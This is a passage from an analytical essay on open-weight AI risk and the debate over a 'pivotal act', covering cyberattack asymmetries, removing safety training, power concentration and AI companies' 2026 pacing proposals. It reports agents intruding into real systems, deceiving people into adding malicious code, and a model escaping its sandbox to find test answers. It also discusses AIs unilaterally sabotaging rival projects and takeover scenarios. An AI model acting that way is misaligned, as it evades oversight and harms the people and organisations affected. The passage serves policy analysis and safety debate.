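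Attackers can use the same models and scaffolds, however, and may find them more useful than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasons Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave in September 2026. An attack either works or doesn't, so an agent can tell when it has succeeded. Defenders often get no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

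As a hypothetical example, if an attacker's agent has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, and failed attempts have no consequences, then 300 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of getting in. If a defender's agent makes 1,000 changes and gets 99 percent of them right, it will still break something about ten times. The defender's agent is far more reliable than the attacker's, but it may still be too unreliable to use.

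Chismon still advised organisations to use agents, beginning with low-risk work such as summarising reports of new threats. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but he warned against waiting for automated defence to arrive. Openness spreads faults as well as repairs, and copied skills often don't receive later fixes.

### How owners remove safeguards

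The main objection to open weights is that anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. A company with a closed model usually runs filters on its servers to block dangerous requests and replies, and also trains the model to refuse such requests. The filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

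Removing a model's safety training is cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had done it with a single chip and less than $200 per model. The largest model then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. Refusals can also disappear by accident, as they did when an agent retrained its own model in Irregular's experiment.

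A developer can instead try to make sure that the model never learns the dangerous skill.

| Safeguard | Where it works | How the owner of open weights can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | The company's servers | Run the model without them |
| Training to refuse | The model's weights | Train the model to comply |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | The model's weights, as missing knowledge | Teach the missing material, which takes data and skill |

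Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that the first two safeguards may do little. US and UK government testers ran it on ExploitBench, which measures a model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In June, NIST, the US standards agency, had considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for such work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped without objecting.

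The best closed models were far stronger than Kimi K3. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, they achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. But the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. A criminal must therefore choose between a weaker model that always helps and a stronger one that often refuses, and it is unclear from the scores alone which is more dangerous.

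### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried the third safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
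|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth, though this doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. The loss was probably small because most of the skill needed to break software is also needed to write and repair it. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and a developer who wants a model that can program this well may be unable to make it bad at hacking.

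Before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Schneier wrote that an open model cannot have guardrails, and that attempts to control AI through limited access, export rules or pauses are futile. The model is a partial exception to his claim about guardrails, since knowledge that was filtered out is still missing after somebody downloads the weights. But one careful developer achieves little alone, because anyone who wanted a slightly better hacking model in October could use DeepSeek's. Filtering may work better for subjects such as biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps less with what ordinary users need.

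### Many powers as a guard against one

The strongest political argument for openness is that a monopoly on powerful AI is dangerous no matter who holds it. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run basic services, and those people can refuse. A government or company with enough obedient agents would no longer need them. A small group in charge of the only powerful AI could watch the whole population, outthink its opponents and perhaps stay in power forever. If many others have their own AI, they can expose the group's plans, protect their own networks and keep working if the group tries to cut them off.

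The dispute over Chinese models shows why some companies care about this independence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes reports that the White House was considering a ban on open-weight models from China, many of which American companies use. Companies in the industry then signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. The signers wanted cheap, specialised open models for most work, but they did not want every model to be open. The most powerful systems would be kept for the hardest problems, which would leave the greatest power with a few companies.

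Dispersing power also disperses the power to do great harm, and open weights may spread that kind of power most effectively. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* pointed out that open weights give weak groups access to a model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. Such a group would need very little computing power to get instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help with laboratory errors, but a great deal to stand up to a company with a huge data centre. Releasing weights could therefore make terrorism easier without doing much to prevent tyranny.

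The argument is stronger when the independent powers are large. Ten governments or companies with their own data centres could check one another, and each would have a lot to lose. A rough model shows why a middle number of parties might be safest. Suppose the chance of one party coming to rule the rest is 30 percent divided by the number of comparable parties, and each party has a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

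| Parties | Chance that one rules the rest | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 26% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, ten parties are much safer than either one or a hundred. When the first risk is *a*/*n* for *n* parties and the second is roughly *b* × *n*, the total is lowest at *n* = √(*a*/*b*), which is 10 here. If better defences made each party a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the safest number would rise to 100. The figures are invented, but people who disagree about openness often disagree about the ratio of *a* to *b*. Those who fear tyranny more than terrorism, or who trust defences, will want more parties.

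### Where harm came from in 2026

The most serious known cases of agents acting against their developers' wishes in 2026 involved closed models. Newport recounts in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered real systems without permission. Martin reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the AI Security Institute in August described harmful activity by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol towards real people and organisations, including attempts to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project.

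People disagree about what these incidents mean. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), classed three of them as Level 2 on its scale for loss of control and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the agents had done what people built them to do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." OpenAI had also switched off some of its model's usual safeguards for the July test. Astral Codex Ten thought such explanations missed the point, because the model had still gone far beyond what its developers wanted.

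Open models have left their test environments too. In August, the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got onto the internet during a test and looked up the answers. It attacked nobody, apparently because the answers were on public sites, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The test used the default settings of software from the AI Security Institute. The institute rejected the company's claim that the software was faulty and said users had to configure it themselves. Furze's *Rogue AI* also mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a group of open-source agents.

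Open models played a clearer part in a separate source of harm, deliberate attacks by people. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining scaffolds designed to test an organisation's defences with either cheap open models or access to other companies' models bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

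The NCSC also gave reasons for calm. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Their activity was noisy, which made it easy to detect, though future scaffolds might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

### Why the record does not settle the question

The laboratory incidents show that keeping weights secret is not enough to keep an agent under control, but they do not show that open agents are safer. Laboratories have the most capable models and give them unusually dangerous tests. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports that many researchers expect loss of control to appear first in closed models for this reason. Once open models catch up, they may behave the same way, and their owners will have no security team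 to notice.

Differences in reporting could also hide a higher risk among open agents. Suppose laboratories run agents a million times, with one serious incident per 100,000 runs, and report all ten incidents. Suppose other owners run open agents 100,000 times, with one serious incident per 10,000 runs, but only a tenth of the incidents become public. The public would hear of ten incidents from laboratories and one from open agents, although each run of an open agent was ten times as likely to cause a serious incident. A fair comparison would need the actual numbers of runs and unreported incidents, which nobody has published.

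The rise in cyberattacks is just as hard to interpret. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models rather than illegally resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some attackers would have switched to the resellers and others might have given up. The fact that an attack is preventable also doesn't mean anyone will prevent it. Organisations have known about most of these weaknesses for years without fixing them, and an agent can now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed.

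Past attacks may also be a poor guide to the attacks that better models make possible. On December 1, a week after its reassuring report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If both models are closed and open ones follow three to ten months later, defenders can use their head start until sometime between March and October 2027, when anyone will be able to download that ability.

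## The argument for a pivotal act and the objections to it

A company with a head start could also use it to stop everyone else from catching up. According to the 2023 argument, whoever is first able to do this will do so through a pivotal act. Critics doubt that such an act would work or be justified, and people sometimes mean different things by the term.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky explained the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, a page on the online reference site Arbital. The page defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Because nobody can measure that, it also describes pivotal acts more practically, as actions that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win", where winning means humanity gets safely through the arrival of superintelligence.

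Arbital explains pivotal acts with a deck of cards in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are ones that destroy the world. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace appears. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1 percent wouldn't be pivotal either. Curing cancer doesn't count, because the dealing would go on as before.

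Most people use "pivotal act" to mean an act that stops all other AI projects, as Herd apparently used it in 2023. Arbital's definition also includes acts that make a good outcome much more likely without stopping anyone. But it requires the result to be good, so it excludes a tyrant shutting down every rival.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (Raemon, 2022) objects to using the term loosely for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a second step. For example, six years would be enough for somebody whose plan needed six years to work. Raemon answered that the people using the term loosely had no such plan, and that some seemed surprised to hear they needed one.

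### Treaties, sabotage and faster research

Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act. An ordinary treaty is further from the definition because many governments carry it out and any of them can withdraw. If a treaty did end the danger, Critch would call it a pivotal process, which reaches the same outcome as a pivotal act but through many steps by many institutions.

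Sabotage usually fails the test because its effects are temporary. If a company's AI wrecked every rival data centre, the rivals would rebuild, and they would have a reason to hurry. Wentworth agreed that even melting all the world's AI chips would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones.

Faster research can count as a pivotal act, but only if the speed-up is enormous. In Arbital's example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times as fast. Each copy then has about 190 years to work on alignment for every week outside. Arbital counts this as pivotal, although the researchers might still fail and rivals are still free to continue. A company that used today's agents to double the speed of its safety research would gain one extra year of work per year, and its rivals would be using similar agents to speed up too.

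| Action | Pivotal act in Arbital's sense? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that delays AGI by five years | No, unless a plan exists for using the time | The danger returns afterwards |
| World government with lasting surveillance of AI | Borderline | It could end the danger, but might fail or turn bad |
| Destroying rivals' data centres once | No | Rivals can rebuild |
| Destroying them and safely preventing new ones | Yes | The danger from rivals ends |
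| Running researchers 10,000 times as fast | Yes | It transforms the odds without stopping anyone |
| Doubling the speed of safety research | Probably not | It is one contribution among many |

### The argument for stopping everyone else

The case for a pivotal act has four premises.

1. As long as the ability to build AGI keeps spreading, somebody will eventually build an unsafe one.
2. One unsafe AGI is enough to cause a disaster that nobody can undo.
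3. No weaker measure will stop every unsafe project.
4. The first project with a sufficiently capable AGI under its control can stop them all.

If all four are true, the first capable project faces a choice between acting and waiting for someone else to cause the disaster.

Yudkowsky argued for the first premise in 2022. He reasoned that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so ever weaker groups become able to build dangerous AI. In his view, restraint by all the largest companies would only delay the danger. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes him as saying that a project that stopped Facebook's AI laboratory would still have to worry about "some eager open-source collaborative" destroying the world a year later. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, so his guess about the lag was reasonable.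 The second premise is much less certain because it depends on whether one attacker can defeat many defenders.

The first premise also makes the fourth harder to satisfy. Suppose a leader has an independent 99.9 percent chance of stopping any given owner of dangerous AI. The leader would have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of them if there were ten, but only a 37 percent chance if there were 1,000 (0.999^1,000). Owners who had downloaded the weights would be the hardest to find. A pivotal act would therefore be easiest before AGI spreads, which fits Herd's prediction that it would happen "pretty quickly". But at that stage the danger from other owners would still be a forecast, so the leader would have the least evidence that the act was necessary.

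### Why a weak AI may not be enough

Yudkowsky thinks there is no "weak pivotal act", the obvious compromise of using an AI that is safe simply because it is weak. Such an act would have to stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people could not do today without AI.

An AI that posts well-informed arguments on social media meets the first condition but stops nobody. An AI that designs microscopic machines to hunt down every AI chip might stop everybody, but it could probably also design a weapon that kills everyone. A worldwide ban on large data centres would need governments willing to enforce it, but it wouldn't need AI.

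Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which most AI runs. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the power an act would need, not as a recommendation, and has said that the known alternatives are too far outside respectable opinion to discuss in public. People keep looking for weaker acts. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a post on whether creating bacteria that decompose metal would qualify.

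Critch agrees that nobody has found a weak pivotal act, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a single project would need an extremely dangerous AI to change the whole world, that is a good reason for no single project to try.

### Who would act

An AI might decide on its own to carry out a pivotal act, even if nobody had given it the goal of saving the world. One commenter on Critch's first essay about pivotal acts pointed out that the end of the world would ruin almost any long-term task. An AI with such a task, or with general instructions to avoid terrible side effects, might therefore decide to stop other AI projects whatever its makers thought, though an intent-aligned AI should ask its owner first.

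Developers who ordered a pivotal act would have to worry about their own government. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether the authorities would arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as chips began to melt. Another thought the AI would need to defeat every country's armed forces, because every country would regard the team as an enemy. Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not provoke governments. He suggested AI-driven propaganda or chip-destroying machines that are very hard to eradicate, though he didn't consider either plan realistic.

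A government can lawfully close projects on its own territory, and it has an army and spies to use against foreign ones. Herd therefore thought a government was more likely than a company to act, but also more likely to start a nuclear war. Closing domestic laboratories would not be a pivotal act by itself, since foreign ones could continue.

### Herd's changing prediction

In August 2024, a little over a year after predicting a quick pivotal act, Herd wrote in the body of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first AGI "probably won't perform a pivotal act". He expected AI to take some time to advance from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought an AGI could not build tiny robots to melt chips during that time, so it would have to hack into existing projects and monitor the world for new ones. Such an attempt could fail or end in nuclear war, and the people in charge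 might not dare to make it.

Even this version made an exception for governments. Herd thought it naive to expect them to leave world-changing power unused.

Two days after publication, he added a note that reversed the prediction. After discussing the essay with readers, he thought the disaster was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would "probably attempt a pivotal act" before it spread, even if doing so was risky. He hoped that talking to a superhuman AGI would frighten them into declaring a worldwide moratorium, enforcing it with as little force as possible, and promising to share the benefits. They could then use their AGI to work out how to build one with good values before somebody vicious took control.

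Over those two days, Herd revised his view of how frightened people would act, but the technology did not change, so the technical obstacles he had described still applied. His later view therefore gives more reason to expect that somebody will try than that anyone will succeed. It also assumes that whoever controls the first AGI will find the argument as convincing as he does.

### If the first attacker wins

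In the body of his essay, Herd claims that a pivotal act would be very difficult and that the first owner to attack would probably win. These claims are hard to reconcile. Wentworth objected that the same abilities make both a pivotal act and a successful attack possible. To win for good, an attacker must prevent anyone from later building an AI that displaces it, and anyone who can do that can perform a pivotal act.

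Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but he replied that a successful act could still be bloody. He argued that decent people might therefore delay until it would be even bloodier, and that the worst owner might act first.

Suppose two owners both have the AI needed for a takeover, which would kill 100 million people now but only 10 million in a year, when AI will be more precise. An owner willing to accept at most 10 million deaths would wait, so a less scrupulous owner willing to accept 100 million would move first and win.

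Part of this disagreement is over the definition of a pivotal act. Wentworth counted any decisive victory, whereas Herd, like Arbital, counted only good ones. Wentworth's point still affects the prediction, because if a first strike can win permanently, the first owner of a capable AGI can strike before any rival is able to. The worst owner can strike only if earlier owners hold back until that person catches up. A company three months ahead of that owner would have that long to decide whether to strike.

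Wentworth's argument shows that no attacker could keep control when pivotal acts are impossible, but it does not show that proliferation would then be safe. An attacker could still kill billions of people by starting a nuclear war, even without gaining anything.

### Critch's case against planning one

Earlier in 2022, Critch had criticised people in the AI safety community who wanted the first project with aligned AGI to shut down all the others by force. By force he meant violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, mass propaganda to get competitors closed down, and ultimatums backed by a display of power.

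He started with what happens long before any such act. A project that plans one must hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, and they will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, its members will begin to wonder which colleagues might turn against the plan. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, even if they are not ready.

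Other companies will also notice the plan, for instance when employees change jobs. They will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and will race harder to build powerful AI first. The plan can increase the danger even if nobody carries it out. In his follow-up, Critch added that a chief executive might also fear such employees, since one could steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company for some greater good.

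Critch also argued that the conclusion does not follow from its premises. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project would probably appear if the world allowed it, but not that the first project therefore has to stop the others itself. On the way to AGI, a company will develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those people can then help to bring in regulation.

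Finally, he thought humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, such as devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. People might need them if an AI escaped onto the internet. But he thought AI developers should not be the ones planning to build or use them, because a company's own AGI might deceive it about when to act, and rivals would have good reason to fear the company.

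### Whether outsiders would listen

Wentworth replied that persuasion had already failed in an easier case, gain-of-function research, in which biologists make germs more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, even though everyone understands what a plague is, the research isn't very profitable, and regulators have plenty of proposals. Wentworth asked why a demonstration of AI would do better, when the dangers are harder to see and the profits are far larger. Yudkowsky similarly told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

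About a year later, Wentworth conceded that his prediction looked somewhat weaker, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. Berkowitz (2026) has since provided stronger evidence against it, reporting in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. They did so without anyone sabotaging them, which supports Critch. But endorsing a slower pace does not guarantee that they will slow down, and a promise by four companies does not bind the developers of open models elsewhere.

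Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning a pivotal act without comparing them with the alternative. He thought a single project was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than a coalition of governments, and that this outweighed all the other considerations.

A pivotal act could be twenty times as likely to succeed as an international agreement and still be the worse plan. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody succeeds in stopping unsafe AI, and zero if somebody does. A group that works for an international agreement has a 1 percent chance of success, which lowers the overall risk to 49.5 percent. A group that plans a pivotal act has a 20 percent chance, but the fear and racing it causes raise the risk to 65 percent if it fails. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 65, or 52 percent. If the risk after failure were only 60 percent,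 the overall risk would be 48 percent and the pivotal act would be slightly better. The dispute therefore depends as much on how rivals would react as on which plan is more feasible.

Some defenders doubt that the reaction would matter much, because companies have plenty of other reasons to race. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, suggested that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that good people who find themselves able to perform one should do so. He thought this would add little to the race, since bad people would seize power whatever the norm was. Critch's worry applies here too, though less strongly. A rival cannot easily tell whether a company is preparing for a pivotal act or would only perform one if the opportunity arose.

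### Whether the alternative also needs force

Critch's follow-up gave an example of how many institutions might reach the same result together. Countries and companies would make the internet much more secure and install a network of pulse devices to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. No single organisation would build or control all of it.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. Another reader thought the detectors would either flag harmless computers as rogue or miss an AI that was good at hiding, and that frequent updates to improve them would give attackers new ways in.

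This reply shows that enforcement can still be harmful when the work is shared, but not that the two plans are equally dangerous. Several governments that each control part of a system can refuse to misuse it, and Critch argues that they can introduce it piece by piece without changing the whole world at once. Defenders of pivotal acts respond that every extra participant adds delay, which could be fatal if a less careful project is only months behind.

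A deeper objection is that safety rarely comes from one decisive action. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Armed police might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but a plant's safety comes mostly from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing another. For example, five independent measures that each remove 40 percent of the remaining risk leave 0.6^5, or about 8 percent of it. A single act with a 90 percent chance of removing all the risk leaves 10 percent on average.

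The reply under the same post was that AGI is unlike anything before it, and that relying on general lessons about complex systems could get everyone killed if AGI is an exception to them. Several weak measures might also all fail for the same reason, for example because an AI can outwit all of them. But the example does expose a gap in the third premise, since the weaker measures might be enough together even if no single one is.

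### Acting in error or with the wrong AI

A project could be mistaken about the need for a pivotal act. If ten projects can each perform one, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it must, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, whoever is most convinced of the need to act makes the decision, and that person may be the one who has made the largest mistake.

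The project would also have to trust its AI. Yudkowsky considers this the main difficulty, because an AI strong enough for a pivotal act could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, and nobody could practise the act beforehand. Misalignment could also affect the decision to carry out the act. Herd thought hesitant leaders might find the courage once their AGI explained the consequences of letting others catch up, but a misaligned AGI that wanted to remove its competitors would give the same explanation.

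Taking longer to test the AI would reduce this danger but give rivals more time. Suppose that a project's AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster if the project uses it now, and a 10 percent chance after six months of testing. If *r* is the chance in each month that a rival causes a disaster first, then waiting leads to disaster with probability

1 − 0.9 × (1 − *r*)^6.

At 2 percent a month, this comes to about 20 percent, so the project should wait. At 5 percent, it comes to 34 percent, and acting at once is safer. The two choices are equally risky at about 4 percent a month. Nobody can measure *r* that precisely, and people who have spent years in a race are likely to overestimate it. The comparison also leaves out every option except acting now or later, which is what Critch objects to.

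### What would come after success

Even if a pivotal act works and the AI does exactly what its developers intended, they must then keep everyone else from building another AGI for as long as people have chips and know how to use them. A reader of Critch's first essay concluded that any genuine pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government. That government would be an unelected singleton that nobody could remove.

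The first rulers may be trustworthy, but their successors may not be. If a government that could never lose power had a 1 percent chance of becoming a tyranny in any given year, the chance of tyranny within 50 years would be about 39 percent. Herd hopes that the winners would hand control to an AI with good values. This would shorten the period of human rule, but it would also make any mistake about those values permanent.

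A defender of a pivotal act can answer that tyranny is better than extinction because people might recover from it. That is a reason to prefer the act to certain extinction, but a much weaker one when the danger is uncertain, because the act would create a real risk of tyranny to prevent a disaster that might never have happened.

The act might not delay AGI for long, either. If it limited everyone to a thousandth of the computing power that AGI requires, and better methods halved the requirement each year, somebody could build AGI within the limit after ten years (2^10 = 1,024). To prevent this, the enforcers would also have to stop research into better methods, and most of that research needs little equipment. Limits on new chips also wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded, or small agents that run on household devices.

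Thomas Cederborg argues in a post listed on LessWrong that the winners may run short of time even if they stop every rival. Pressure to launch a more powerful AI soon could also come from inside the winning project. For instance, its members might disagree about what to do next, and one group might want to finish before another took over. If they then chose the wrong goal for that AI, having no competitors would not help them.

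### What AI company leaders said in November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies are among the people most likely to face this choice first. In late November 2026 they argued in public about a related question, whether humans should let superintelligent AI make important decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously said people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but would also want to stay in charge in many cases.

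Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

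None of them was discussing a pivotal act. Somebody who lets an AI make medical decisions has not agreed to let it sabotage foreign laboratories, and a company that kept full control of its AI could still order it to sabotage them. But Amodei's principle is relevant, because a private company that stopped all its rivals by force would be sacrificing other people's self-determination for security, without any democratic process.

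The dispute also bears on whether an AI would act on its own judgement. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. If that training works, it makes an unauthorised pivotal act less likely, but it would not prevent one that the company or a government ordered. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He was talking about national defence and did not propose using AI to shut down other projects, but a government could use similar reasoning to justify a pivotal act as self-defence.

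Amodei has also said that recursive self-improvement may need limits, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This and the September statements are closer to Critch's approach than to Yudkowsky's. In 2022 Critch was relieved to find that no successful AI laboratory he had talked to accepted the case for a pivotal act, and nothing the leaders said in November suggests that this has changed. But their statements are only modest evidence against Herd's prediction, because a company planning sabotage would not announce it, and because Herd was predicting what people will do once they have an AGI that can stop the others, which none of these leaders claims to have.

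## Limiting the spread by agreement, defence or deterrence

The argument for a pivotal act fails if a milder measure would prevent the disaster. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many, from treaties and chip controls to better defences. For each one, it helps to ask what it restricts, who has to cooperate, and whether it affects models and code that developers have already published.

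### Critch's pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes replacing a pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which many institutions share the work. For example, one company might design his pulse devices for shutting down rogue AI, and several governments might install them on their own territory. Critch argues that trying this is safer, partly because nobody would see one group preparing to change the whole world alone, but he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

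After Yudkowsky objected that somebody would still have to force unwilling countries to take part, another commenter restated the dispute in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies the public will currently consider. On the strongest version of this reading, every plan that would work includes something most people would now reject.

The pulse devices fit that description. One reader pointed out that non-nuclear pulse weapons still use explosives, so acting on a false alarm would be something like firing a missile, perhaps into China or Russia. The same reader, who knew computer security well, thought engineers could make some systems almost impossible to hack by giving them fixed code and very few inputs. A detector of rogue AI would have many inputs and frequent updates, so it could not be protected this way.

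The objection is weaker as a general rule, because the Overton window moves. In 2022 few people expected the heads of the leading AI companies to ask for legal limits on their own work, and by late 2026 several had done so. Burning every GPU is also much further outside the window than any of the measures below. Opinion would still have to move far enough before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.

### Slowing the leading companies

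On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require. It did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, named the open-source community as a partner in this work.

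A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Companies therefore want tools to verify that their rivals are keeping to an agreement. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a debate about what a verification system might look like, so its design was still an open question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argued that Anthropic had understated how hard such control would be.

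Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. His law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit the pace of development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

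The most specific limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, during which a company could not use it for research into better models. Amodei calls this a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the shorter period as a sign of pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

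A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the one before. During a wait of *d* days, the old model does work that would have taken the new one *d*/*s* days, so the company loses

*d* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 60, the loss is 20 days. The table adds this up over six generations of models and compares the result with Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, who used a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

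| Wait | Loss per generation in the example | Loss over six generations | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 28 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 120 days | 126 days |

Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give "even an extra year or two". On these figures, the waiting period alone would add far less. The wait would matter more if AI began to build its successors very quickly. If a company could train a new model every ten days, a 60-day wait would mean that each gain took 70 days, instead of ten, to feed into the next.

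Other steps may add more time. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed a different step on the same day, shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before passing the next limit.

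All these plans restrain a small number of companies, which makes agreement easier. But by early December the only formal commitment was a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on September 29. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The strongest open-weight models come from China, and an American law would not bind their developers. None of the plans would affect a model that people have already downloaded.

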